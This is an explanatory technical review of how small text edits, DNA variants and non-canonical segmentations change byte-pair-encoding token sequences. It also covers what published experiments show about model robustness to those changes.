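| Merges | Measured reach (bytes) | Earlier bound (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 4 | 49 |
| 400 | 14 | 638 |
| 1,600 | 28 | 3,287 |
| 6,400 | 51 | 17,579 |
| 25,600 | 98 | 82,483 |
| 50,000 | 129 | 167,515 |

Between 400 and 25,600 merges, each fourfold increase in the merge budget roughly doubles the reach. The bound is so much higher because it assumes that every rule in the list can carry the change further. In the worst case Nidhögg found for the full list, a chain of only 67 rules carried it.

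Most of these calculations apply GPT-2's merge list to the whole text at once, without splitting it into pre-tokens, so the 244 self-pairs don't show that a typo in one word can move the boundaries in the next. Nidhögg also recalculated the reach of appended text within single pre-tokens and found it to be 129 bytes in a run of letters, 42 in digits, 65 in other symbols and 1 in whitespace.

### Updating tokens as text changes

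In chat systems, text grows with every message, so it is useful to limit how far appended text can affect the existing tokens. *Component-Weighted Centroid Search for Exact Incremental BPE* (2026) explains that tokenising the whole conversation after each addition repeats work, but tokenising only the new part can give the wrong result because a merge may cross the join between old and new text.

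Berglund and van der Merwe give a procedure for joining two tokenised texts. It retokenises a small window around the join and compares the window's first and last new tokens with the existing ones. If both match, it keeps the existing tokens outside the window. If either doesn't, it extends the window by one token on that side and tries again. To replace a letter in the middle of a text, the procedure keeps the tokens wholly before or after the edit, tokenises the piece between them, and makes two joins.

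This works because two correct segmentations that share a token can be cut and rejoined at that token. The running time depends on how soon the program finds a match. In the earlier example, where adding one *c* turns every `abc` into `cab`, the window would grow to the end of the text, and the procedure could take longer than segmenting the whole text from scratch.

*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) deals with text that grows one byte at a time. After each byte, its algorithm finds only the last token of the new segmentation. Removing the last token from a correct segmentation leaves the correct segmentation of the text before it, so a program that stores the last token at each position can recover the whole sequence by working backwards from the end, one token at a time.

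A streaming tokeniser can safely output a token only when later text can't change it. In the toy tokeniser trained on *low*, *lower*, *newest* and *widest*, the letters *low* don't determine the first token, because an end-of-word mark would turn `low` into `low_`. If the next letter is *e*, `low` is final, since no rule can join it to anything that starts with *e*.

The ideal streaming tokeniser would output each token as soon as no continuation of the text could change it. *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (2026) left open whether an efficient program could do this for byte-pair encoding alone. Nidhögg proved that one can. There are infinitely many continuations, but any token that crosses the current end of the text must come from the finite vocabulary. The program therefore only needs to try the possible endings of the vocabulary's tokens, along with the case where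 the text stops there.

Adding a pre-tokeniser makes it harder to output every token at the earliest possible moment. *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* shows that no efficient algorithm can do this for all combinations of pre-tokeniser and merge list, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper gives a fast algorithm that may output tokens later, but the extra delay grows at most in proportion to the number of merges times the length of the longest token.

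### How pre-tokens keep most edits local

If an edit changes a letter inside a word without changing how the text is divided into pre-tokens, the merges in every other pre-token stay the same.

This gives a much lower limit than the theorem does. A ten-letter English word with its leading space has eleven characters, or twelve after one insertion. Even if each character became a separate token, the token distance would be at most 12. The averages that Tao and colleagues measured for substituted characters are well within that limit.

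A missing space, or a digit in place of a letter, changes where the text is divided, but it still affects the tokens of only one or two words.

Long numbers can be an exception in tokenisers that divide them into groups of three digits. If the groups start from the left, 123456789 becomes `123 456 789`, and adding a 4 at the front gives `412 345 678 9`. If each group is one token, all three original tokens change and a fourth is added, so the token distance is 4. The pre-tokeniser itself carries the change to the end of the number, much as a self-pair does in a run of identical letters, except that here the tokens also change.

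Pre-tokens put no fixed limit on how far an edit's effect can spread when they can be arbitrarily long, as in languages written without spaces. Berglund and van der Merwe warn that a system that depends on short pre-tokens could be open to attack through long unbroken strings. In sequences without word boundaries, such as DNA, pre-tokens do not limit the spread at all.

Even without pre-tokens, some pairs of letters stop an edit from spreading. If no token in the vocabulary contains *x* followed by *y*, there is always a token boundary between them, and a change before the *x* can't affect the tokens from the *y* onwards. In the toy vocabulary, no token contains *r* followed by the end-of-word mark, so every word that ends in *r* has such a barrier. As the merge budget grows, more pairs of letters occur together inside tokens, so there are fewer of these barriers.

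### A comparison with arithmetic coding

An edit changes the output of a subword tokeniser much less than it changes the output of some other text compression methods. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) compared a standard subword tokeniser, built with the SentencePiece library, with two methods based on arithmetic coding. Arithmetic coding represents a whole text as one binary number. A small language model estimates the probability of each next byte, and the coder uses these probabilities to narrow the range in which the number must lie. The researchers then cut the resulting bits into eight-bit tokens.

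To test how stable the tokens were, they took one sentence about elephants and put each of 500 common English words in front of it. They tokenised all 500 versions with each method and measured the token distance between every pair. With the subword tokeniser, the distances were always small because only the tokens of the first word changed. With arithmetic coding, they were consistently large because a different first word changes the probabilities the model gives to everything after it, so the codes differ throughout.

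The third method, Equal-Info Windows, gave distances in between. It ends each window of text just before the window's code would exceed a fixed number of bits (16 in this test), then restarts both the coder and the model. Each window's code therefore depends only on the text inside it. A new first word can shift where the windows begin, but once two versions start a window at the same letter, the rest of their tokens are identical. Because only a few alignments are possible, many pairs of sentences shared most of their tokens.

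Equal-Info Windows can still give the same word different tokens within one sentence. With 16-bit tokens, the pieces for *elephants* included `ele pha nts,` in one place and `eleph ants,` in another, because the windows began at different points in the word. The subword tokeniser split the word into `elephant` and `s` all three times.

Models trained on the plain arithmetic-coded text predicted its tokens no better than chance. The researchers attribute this mainly to the coding procedure being hard to learn, since the same failure occurred when the small model ignored context. Models could learn from the windowed version, and the best of them predicted text better than byte-level models given the same computation. They still did worse than models with subword tokens, which the researchers suspect is partly because the link between words and tokens is unstable.

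## What happens in sequences without words, such as DNA?

DNA has no spaces or punctuation, so it has no pre-tokens to contain an edit's effect. How many tokens a changed letter affects depends mainly on how the tokeniser cuts the sequence. With fixed blocks, one inserted letter changes nearly every later block, while byte-pair encoding can produce the same tokens as before soon after the edit. In one published test, insertions and deletions seem to disrupt byte-pair encoding badly, probably in large part because of how the test compares token boundaries.

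### Why small changes matter in DNA

DNA is written with four letters, A, C, G and T, one for each chemical base, and the human genome is about 3 billion letters long. Li, Dey and colleagues (2025) report in *BMFM-DNA* that single-letter variants occur almost once per 1,000 letters on average, and that 93% of the variants associated with diseases and other traits lie outside the regions that code for proteins.

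Short insertions and deletions (indels) can be especially harmful in protein-coding regions. Cells read these regions three letters at a time, so one extra letter changes how they read the rest of the gene.

Most readers can ignore a typo in English, but a one-letter variant in DNA may be harmless or cause a disease. A DNA tokeniser therefore has to keep the variant visible to the model, and ideally it leaves the tokens of the surrounding sequence unchanged.

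### Single letters and fixed blocks

The simplest scheme makes each letter a token, so token distance equals character distance. Malusare, Kothandaraman and colleagues (2023) chose it for this reason in *Understanding the Natural Language of DNA using Encoder-Decoder Foundation Models*. The drawback is that it produces long token sequences, and the computation needed for standard attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with each other, grows with the square of the number of tokens. On their hardware, standard attention could handle only 512 letters, and they needed a form of attention that uses less computation to reach 16,384.

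Another scheme cuts the sequence into blocks of k letters, called k-mers. The table shows a 16-letter sequence in blocks of four.

| Change | Blocks | Token distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | `GATT ACAG GCTT CAAG` | 0 |
| Fifth letter changed from A to T | `GATT TCAG GCTT CAAG` | 1 |
| T inserted after the fifth letter | `GATT ATCA GGCT TCAA G` | 4 |
| TTTT inserted after the fifth letter | `GATT ATTT TCAG GCTT CAAG` | 2 |

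When a sequence is split into four-letter blocks, a substitution changes one block, but a one-letter insertion changes every block from that point on. In a sequence of 8,000 letters, one letter inserted in the middle would change about 1,000 of the 2,000 blocks. Inserting four letters in a row changes fewer blocks than inserting one, because the later blocks line up again.

The same thing can happen without a mutation. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *DNABERT-2* that if a program starts reading the same stretch of DNA one letter later, the resulting blocks are very different. The model then has to learn that both token sequences represent nearly the same DNA.

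Overlapping blocks avoid the shift. The sequence above would start `GATT ATTA TTAC`, with each block starting one letter after the previous one. Every letter away from the ends is in k blocks, so one substitution changes k tokens, and a one-letter insertion requires at most k token edits. But the token sequence is almost as long as the DNA. The overlap also undermines a common training method in which the model predicts hidden tokens, because the neighbouring blocks contain most of the hidden letters. Niktab and Patel (2026), in *DNATokenizer*, describe overlapping blocks as now generally discouraged. They list HyenaDNA and Evo 2 as models that use single letters and the Nucleotide Transformer as one that uses separate blocks.

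### Byte-pair encoding on DNA

Zhou and colleagues replaced the blocks with byte-pair encoding in their model DNABERT-2. They built vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 tokens from the genomes of many species and trained models with three of these vocabularies. They chose 4,096 tokens as the best balance between accuracy and the amount of computation, and the token sequences were about a fifth as long as the DNA. GROVER, another DNA model, uses only 610 tokens, none longer than 16 letters.

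Byte-pair encoding has no fixed grid to shift. Suppose a tokeniser has four merge rules, T + T, C + A, A + G and G + A, in that order. It splits the sequence from the table and the version with one inserted T as follows:

- Original: `GA TT A CA G G C TT CA AG`
- With the insertion: `GA TT A T CA G G C TT CA AG`

The token distance is 1, and all ten original tokens remain. With other rules or another inserted letter, the neighbouring tokens could change too, but the segmentation matches the original again from the next shared boundary. Long repeats are a likely exception because of self-pairs.

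The small alphabet probably also limits the damage from substitutions. There are only 1,364 possible DNA strings of one to five letters, so a vocabulary of 4,096 has room for all of them, whereas a misspelt English word is rarely a token. In the tokenised human genome, Li and colleagues found that tokens of four and five letters were the most common. Changing one letter in such a token may often produce another token, so the change would be a single token substitution. The new token is also unlikely to be rare, because most tokens in their vocabularies occurred more than 300,000 times in the genome. Typos in English, by contrast, often produce fragments that are rare in a model's training data.

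Li and colleagues also tried adding known variants to the alphabet. They took 20 million variants from a public database and estimated how common each was. At each variable position, they sampled two of the possible versions and wrote the pair as one special character. This required 121 characters, which they took from a classical Chinese poem. They trained one byte-pair tokeniser on the ordinary reference genome and another on the variant-encoded one, each with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

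The two vocabularies shared 84.3% of their tokens. Tokens that contained a variant made up 6.8% of the second vocabulary and tended to be shorter than the others. A model trained on the variant-encoded genome did slightly better than its counterpart on five of six tasks. On detecting promoters, the regions where a cell starts to copy a gene, it scored 93.5 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for its counterpart. The two models tied at predicting which variants are linked to which diseases, the task that depends most directly on single letters. Since the models differed in both training text and tokeniser, these results don't show how much the tokeniser contributed.

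In a harder test, the model had to distinguish promoters with variants in their natural positions from the same promoters with variants in random positions. It scored 64.6, compared with 57.0 for a model without the earlier training. The pretrained model had therefore learned something about where variants occur, but not enough to separate the two groups reliably.

### A test of token stability

A newer approach trains the model to choose the boundaries itself. *DNACHUNKER* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to turn each letter and its context into a vector, and starts a new token where the cosine similarity between neighbouring vectors is zero or less. A second stage groups the resulting tokens in the same way. The target at each stage is to keep about a third of the units it receives, which gives tokens of about three letters after the first stage and nine after the second.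 *LDARNet* (Ledneva and Kuznetsov, 2026) also learns boundaries from the sequence, because fixed cuts can split short functional patterns.

Kim and colleagues compared their segmenter with a standard byte-pair tokeniser on variants from ClinVar, a public archive of human variants and their medical significance. They drew 1,000 variants from each of four categories: harmless and disease-causing single-letter variants, and harmless and disease-causing indels. They tokenised the sequence with and without each variant and gave each pair a similarity score, which is the average of two terms:

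- The boundary term is the number of boundary positions that the two segmentations share, divided by the number of different positions in either of them.
- The content term is the edit similarity of the two token sequences, presumably 1 minus the normalised token distance.

| Segmenter | Single-letter, harmless | Single-letter, disease-causing | Indel, harmless | Indel, disease-causing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
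| Byte-pair encoding | 0.9993 | 0.9994 | 0.751 | 0.743 |
| Learned, first stage | 0.9987 | 0.9985 | 0.851 | 0.849 |
| Learned, second stage | 0.9940 | 0.9934 | 0.793 | 0.790 |

For single-letter variants, byte-pair encoding was at least as stable as the learned segmenter. This is plausible because the learned boundaries depend on context in both directions, so changing one letter can move boundaries some distance away. For insertions and deletions, the first learned stage scored 0.10 higher than byte-pair encoding, and Kim and colleagues conclude that their segmenter is more robust to these changes.

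A trained byte-pair tokeniser ignores the frequencies of substrings in a new sequence, so a mutation can cause cascading shifts only by enabling or blocking particular merges. This contradicts one explanation for the weakness of byte-pair encoding, that a mutation causes these shifts by altering local substring frequencies.

### How the score counts an insertion

The boundary term depends on how the program numbers positions after an insertion or deletion. If it counts from the start of each sequence, one inserted letter moves every later boundary up by one position, even where the tokens are identical. Kim and colleagues don't mention correcting for this.

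In the four-rule example, the ten original tokens end at positions 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 16. After the insertion, the eleven tokens end at 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 17. The two lists contain fifteen distinct positions and share six of them, so the boundary term is 0.40. Three of those matches (8, 9 and 10) are coincidences, because the boundaries there fall after different letters of the original sequence. With a content term of 0.90, the score is 0.65. If the program subtracted one from every position above 5 in the second list, the two sets would be identical and the score would be 0.95.

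In a long window, the penalty approaches a fixed value. If an insertion in the middle of 1,000 tokens leaves all the later tokens unchanged, the 500 boundaries before it match and the 500 after it move by one position. The segmentations then share about 500 of 1,500 distinct positions, which gives a boundary term of about a third. The content term is close to 1, so the score is about two thirds. This is an inference from the formula and ignores accidental matches.

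Accidental matches are more common when tokens are short. If boundaries were placed at random and tokens averaged five letters, about one in five later boundaries would match by accident.

| Segmenter | Approximate letters per token | Expected score without realignment | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Learned, first stage | 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Learned, second stage | 9 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

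The expected scores are for an indel in the middle of the window that changes almost no tokens. The byte-pair encoding score of 0.75 is close to what such an indel would produce without realignment. With realignment, that score would mean that an average indel disrupted roughly a quarter of the window, even though single-letter variants disrupted less than a thousandth. The positions were therefore probably not realigned, and most of the drop from 0.999 to 0.75 is probably an artefact of the score.

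Shorter tokens could account for about 0.04 of the learned segmenter's 0.10 lead in the first stage. They can't explain the second stage's lead, because its tokens should be longer than the byte-pair tokeniser's and so match by accident less often. The second stage's boundaries may be clustered, which would produce more accidental matches than randomly scattered boundaries would, or its tokens may really be more stable. Realigning the positions and scoring the same variants again would help to separate these explanations.

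The reported uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either. An earlier version of the paper gives 0.046 as the standard error of the byte-pair score for harmless indels. But the mean of 1,000 scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above about 0.016, so the figure must be something else, perhaps the spread of the individual scores.

### Why single-letter variants score 0.999

Malusare and colleagues make a common argument against multi-letter tokens, including those produced by byte-pair encoding. They say that changing one letter maps a fragment to a completely different vocabulary entry, so a small change has an outsized effect. This can be true despite the score of 0.999, because the score averages the change over the whole window.

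The table shows the score for a substitution that changes two tokens and moves the boundary between them, assuming five letters per token.

| Window in letters | Tokens | Tokens changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 0.902 |
| 500 | 100 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 8,200 | 1,640 | 2 | 0.999 |

Kim and colleagues don't give the length of their test window, but its minimum length can be calculated from the score. A substitution always changes at least one token, which lowers the content term by at least one divided by the number of tokens, and the whole score by half of that. A loss of 0.0007 therefore means the window had at least about 700 tokens, or some 3,600 letters. If it had 8,192 letters, the length they use for training, the loss would correspond to about two changed tokens, or fewer if boundaries also moved. That would be somewhat fewer than the 2.7 to 3.7 tokens that Tao and colleagues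 measured for one changed character in ordinary text.

Byte-pair encoding therefore appears to confine most single-letter variants to a few tokens, but those tokens contain the letter that may matter medically. The score doesn't measure how the model uses those tokens, which determines their effect on a prediction. Harmless and disease-causing variants received almost identical scores, although a model that predicts disease would need to respond to them differently.

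## Can the tokens change when the text does not?

The tokens can change because a tokeniser's vocabulary usually allows many token sequences for a text besides the canonical one. Switching to one of these, called retokenisation, changes the tokens a model receives but not the text, so the token distance can be large while the character distance is zero. Researchers can therefore test how much of a typo's effect could come from the new tokens alone. Small instruction-tuned models are fairly robust to retokenisation in English but often less robust in other languages. A small token distance doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy.

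### Counting the segmentations of a word

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to cut the word. *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) gives the example of *table*, whose five letters allow 16 potential segmentations. Real vocabularies lack many of the pieces, so the actual number is lower. In an example from *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026), the vocabulary contains `d`, `o`, `g`, `do` and `og` but not `dog`, so it allows three segmentations of *dog* instead of four.

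The toy tokeniser's vocabulary allows 13 of the 64 possible ways to split *newest* and its end mark. The first half can be `new`, `ne w` or `n e w`, and the second half can be `est_`, `est _`, `es t _` or `e s t _`, which gives twelve combinations. The thirteenth way is the canonical token `newest_`. The other twelve share no token with it, so their token distances from it range from 2 to 7. Three of them, including `new es t _`, are at a distance of 4, the same as the typo *newst*.

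The numbers multiply from word to word. Ten words with 13 segmentations each have about 138 billion between them.

To draw a segmentation at random, a program can first count the ways to finish the word after each possible first token, then choose the first token in proportion to those counts. For *newest*, it would pick `n`, `ne` or `new` with probability 4/13 each and `newest_` with probability 1/13. Repeating this for each later token gives each of the 13 segmentations an equal chance. Most random draws have many more tokens than the canonical segmentation. For *newest*, they average 4.2 tokens instead of one.

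### Separating spelling from segmentation

If a model gives a wrong answer when the prompt contains *newst*, the error may be caused by the missing letter, the four unexpected tokens, or both. Giving the model `new es t _` instead restores the letter and keeps the token distance at 4. A similar loss of accuracy would suggest that the new segmentation is enough to cause the loss. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, prefer retokenisation to typos and paraphrases because it leaves the bytes of the prompt unchanged.

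A weakness of the comparison is that retokenised text, which looks normal to a reader, can be rarer in the training data than misspelled text. Web text contains many misspellings, and the tokeniser gives each one its canonical segmentation, so the training data may contain a common typo in exactly the tokens used in the test. It will rarely, if ever, contain a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens.

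### How much accuracy remains

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to answer requests) on 20 benchmarks, ranging from school science questions to competition mathematics. The table gives each model's score on retokenised prompts as a percentage of its normal score, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
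|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models with higher normal scores also kept more of those scores. All three models kept more on free-form questions than on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because models write their own answers in canonical tokens, so a longer answer soon gives them canonical tokens to work from.

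Some large losses don't show up in the averages. OLMo-2's score on the harder of two sets of science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random segmentation. That is 51% of its normal score, but guessing among the four options would get 25% of the questions right, so the model kept only 28% of its advantage over guessing.

Retokenisation can also improve a model's accuracy, so distance from the canonical segmentation does not measure damage. The tokeniser of Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes `100 000 0`. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as in `1 000 000`, the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting the prompt into characters raised its accuracy at describing what a piece of code does from 68.6% to 82.9%.

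These tests were almost all in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) covers 27 languages and six benchmarks. With random segmentation, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its normal score on average, about twice its loss in the English tests, though the benchmarks differed. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into more pieces. The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Tamil and Bengali, because Qwen's canonical segmentation of them is close to single characters.

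Retokenised prompts are usually longer, and length alone might explain the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this on science questions by keeping only retokenisations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so where the token boundaries fall matters too.

All these models are small by current standards. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss on one question-answering benchmark fell from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 10.8% with 14 billion, so larger models may lose less.

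### Reading retokenised text and continuing it

A base model, which has learned only to continue text, can't write a fluent continuation of a retokenised prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave prompts split into characters to models at successive stages of training. They scored spelling as the share of output words found in a list of 10,000 common English words. No base model scored above 0.317. One base model's answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of requests and responses.

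To find out which part of that stage mattered, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a spelling score of 0.786, and replacing the chat markers with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked. When they joined each request to its response with no separator, the score fell to 0.070. The score was also low (0.181) when they kept the markers but split a response in two and presented the first part as the request. The model apparently needs to learn that the answer is a separate turn that doesn't have to continue the text of the prompt.

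Zheng and colleagues propose that models understand retokenised words but take them for misspellings. A base model then imitates the supposed errors, while a fine-tuned model answers in its own style. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this:

- Asked to repeat a word that had been split into characters, correcting any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%.
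- Asked to pick the misspelling from a real typo in canonical tokens and a correct word split into characters, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

The second result shows that the models couldn't distinguish the two words. It doesn't quite show that they classified the correct word as a misspelling, since a model that detected no error in either word would also score about 50%.

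Jain and colleagues found further evidence that models can read such text. They gave OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage split into tokens at random, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and told it that the two were identical. On the second copy, the model's average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, was about 0.06, compared with 2.5 when it saw the passage only once. The typical probability was therefore 94% instead of 8%. This ability grew gradually during pretraining. It thus seems that pretraining teaches a model to read other segmentations and fine-tuning teaches it to answer them fluently.

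The results are less clear on programming problems. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning sharply raised OLMo-2's success on retokenised prompts, but it also raised its success on ordinary prompts. They conclude that robustness to segmentation comes with general competence and isn't a separate skill.

### Retokenised prompts compared with misspelled ones

The same study compares retokenisation with misspelling on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Jain and colleagues made many retokenised copies and many misspelled copies of each prompt. Each typo either doubled a letter or replaced it with one from a neighbouring key. The model always output its most likely next token, so any variety in its programs came from the prompts. The score was the chance that at least one of k copies led to a program that passed the tests.

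Misspelled prompts did better than retokenised ones for every k. This is surprising if a typo is a change of segmentation plus a spelling error, because the misspelled prompts should then do worse. Ordinary prompts with random sampling of the output did better than both.

Jain and colleagues suggest that visible changes to the wording lead the model to a wider range of solutions. But the typo and retokenisation treatments also differed in size. The typos affected only the English description of each problem, while retokenisation seems to have covered the surrounding code as well. The retokenised prompts were also the longest in tokens. Both treatments used a rate between 0 and 1, but the same rate doesn't produce the same token distance. The result therefore doesn't show that segmentation does more harm than spelling. A fair test would match the two treatments in token distance.

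The two treatments, typos and retokenisation, looked more alike inside the model. Jain and colleagues recorded the vector for the prompt's last token at several layers and measured how far each treatment moved it. For both, the average shift settled down during pretraining in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The model had learned to treat the different segmentations as similar but not identical.

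### Phantom edits

Models also don't have to use the canonical segmentation when they generate text. *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (2018) points out that a subword model can produce the same sentence in any segmentation by predicting smaller units.

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, found apparent cases in a word-replacement task. They put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, leaving out very common words such as *the*, and told open models from four families to replace only the bracketed words. In more than 11,000 trials, they recorded three outcomes:

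- The model replaced the word.
- It repeated the word with the same tokens.
- It repeated the word with different tokens.

They call the third outcome a phantom edit and describe eight types. Some split a word differently, so that *unbelievable* became `un bel ievable` and *HIV* became `H IV`. Others involved spaces or line breaks. Phantom edits occurred in every model family, and larger models didn't reliably make fewer.

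Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the model "believes" it has made the replacement, because the token IDs have changed. They observed that the model repeated a word it was supposed to replace and that the tokens differed, but they didn't test whether the model treated this as an edit. There are at least two simpler explanations.

Brackets can change a word's token without changing the word. A word straight after a bracket has no leading space, so its token often differs from the usual one. If only one of the two texts being compared has the brackets, even an exact copy of the word can get a different token ID. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced one token with one other token. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute these mainly to pairs of tokens that differ only in the leading space. Many of the new tokens could be canonical for the word's new surroundings. Running the tokeniser on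 the model's output text would show which ones are, because it would return canonical tokens unchanged.

The second explanation is a false start, which could account for some of the 19.7% of cases where the word came back in more tokens than before. An instruction to replace *unbelievable* may make the model less likely to choose that word's usual tokens, but not necessarily less likely to choose `un`, which could also begin *unlikely*. Once the model has written `un`, the original word may be the most probable continuation. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 also allowed less likely tokens.

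A useful baseline would be how often the same models changed the tokens of words they were supposed to leave alone. If the rate were similar, phantom edits would be a by-product of copying, not a result of the model treating a token change as an edit. Some phantom edits also change the text slightly. When a model writes *However* after a line break instead of a space, the word is the same but the character distance is not zero.

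Ayoobi and colleagues then blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5%, and most models also repeated fewer words unchanged. They take this as evidence that the models could already find replacements. But blocking the tokens that spell a word makes the word harder to write, so more replacements would be likely under any of these explanations.

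### Scoring alternative tokenisers by token distance

Engineers sometimes replace the program that turns text into tokens but keep the model, usually to speed up tokenization. They then measure the new program's quality by the token distance between its output and the canonical segmentation. Three studies report this distance, and two of them also measured the effect on the model's performance.

Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, wanted to tokenize text without the merge list because the list can reveal information about the training data. They gave Qwen-2-7B-Instruct text tokenized by two methods that need only the vocabulary. One takes the longest matching token from left to right, and the other finds the segmentation with the fewest tokens. For comparison, they shuffled the merge rules, split the text into characters, and deleted 149,802 rules, nearly the whole list.

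| Method | Token distance | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Czech to English (BLEU) | Open-ended writing (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 65.6% | 18.4 | 0.904 |
| Fewest tokens | 0.139 | 67.8% | 13.0 | 0.927 |
| Longest match | 0.165 | 70.5% | 12.8 | 0.985 |
| Shuffled rules | 0.959 | 61.7% | 3.5 | 0.245 |
| Characters | 0.964 | 62.4% | 5.2 | 0.399 |
| Deleted rules | 0.966 | 62.8% | 5.3 | 0.170 |

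MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. The distances are for the prompts in the open-ended task.

Token distance separates the two mild methods from the three severe ones, but it is a poor predictor of the size of the loss. At a distance of about 0.96, multiple-choice accuracy fell by less than four points, while open-ended writing scores fell sharply. The longest-match method was further from the standard than the fewest-tokens method, yet it scored better on both tasks. The three severe methods had almost the same distance, but their scores for open-ended writing ranged from 0.170 to 0.399.

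The open-ended task asked the model to continue a scientific text. The degraded outputs included words with spaces between their letters, similar to how base models imitated the supposed misspellings in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

The severe distances are also smaller than they would be under the normalisation used by Tao and colleagues. Sawada and Goyal appear to divide by the length of the longer sequence, which caps the result at 1. Their figures imply a canonical prompt of about 180 tokens, and the character version was 797 token edits away on average, so dividing by the canonical length would give about 4.4 instead of 0.964.

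*BlockBPE* (You, 2025) describes a tokeniser for graphics processors that gains speed by skipping the usual division into pre-tokens. The paper's similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of token distance to input length. The paper also compares BlockBPE with a standard tokeniser on four benchmarks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Similarity | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, BlockBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
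| MMLU | 0.999 | 69.2% | 68.1% |
| AGIEval (standardised exams) | 0.998 | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 0.989 | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.989 | 78.1% | 22.4% |

GPQA and GSM8K have the same similarity score, but accuracy stayed the same on GPQA and fell by 56 points on GSM8K. You's paper attributes the fall to numbers. Without pre-tokens, 1000 can become `10 00` instead of `100 0`, and a mathematics problem depends on its numbers. GPQA is a weak comparison, though, because the model was already close to the 25% it could get by guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

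The unit of length is also unclear. You's formula divides by the length of the input string, which could be measured in characters or tokens. If it is measured in tokens, a similarity of 0.989 means one token edit in every 91 tokens. If it is measured in characters, and a token averages four characters, the same similarity means one token edit in every 23 tokens.

*LLBPE* (Kovilur, Shekar and Azad, 2026) uses the same formula and specifies that the units are tokens. Its tokeniser, also for graphics processors, works on many blocks of text at once and misses any merge that crosses a block boundary. Its output was close to 99% similar to a standard tokeniser's on two novels by Mark Twain and 96% similar on *War and Peace*. Longer blocks gave higher scores because there were fewer boundaries.

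Kovilur and colleagues did not test the effect on a model. The GSM8K result shows that a serious loss is possible even with a score of 99%. The effect may well be milder here, because the block boundaries fall at arbitrary points in the text rather than specifically at numbers.

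## Does token distance predict how much a model's behaviour changes?

Token distance partly predicts how much a model's behaviour changes. At the same noise rate, scattered character errors disturb both the tokens and the model's output more than deleted words do. Much of that gap arises because corrupting 10% of characters damages about four times as many words as deleting 10% of words. Models that share a tokeniser have the same token distance for any given edit, but they can respond to it very differently.

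### The models, the noise and the two readouts

Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, and 18 language models, which predict the next token. The language models came from nine families and had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

The researchers corrupted English text in four main ways. They replaced characters at random, deleted whole words, replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, and imitated scanning errors such as reading *rn* as *m*. The noise rate ranged from 0 to 50%, and was the fraction of words deleted or, for the other three methods, the fraction of characters corrupted.

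The main measure for the embedding models was their score on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the similarity of the model's vectors. Tao and colleagues report how much of the clean score remains under noise.

For the language models, they compared the probabilities of the next token after the clean text and after the noisy text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the divergence is

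JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where the sums run over every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no possible token in common. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the noise makes them equally likely, the divergence is about 0.10.

### Token distances at a 10% noise rate

Tao and colleagues measured the normalised token distance for five tokenisers at a noise rate of 10%.

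| Tokeniser | Words deleted | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
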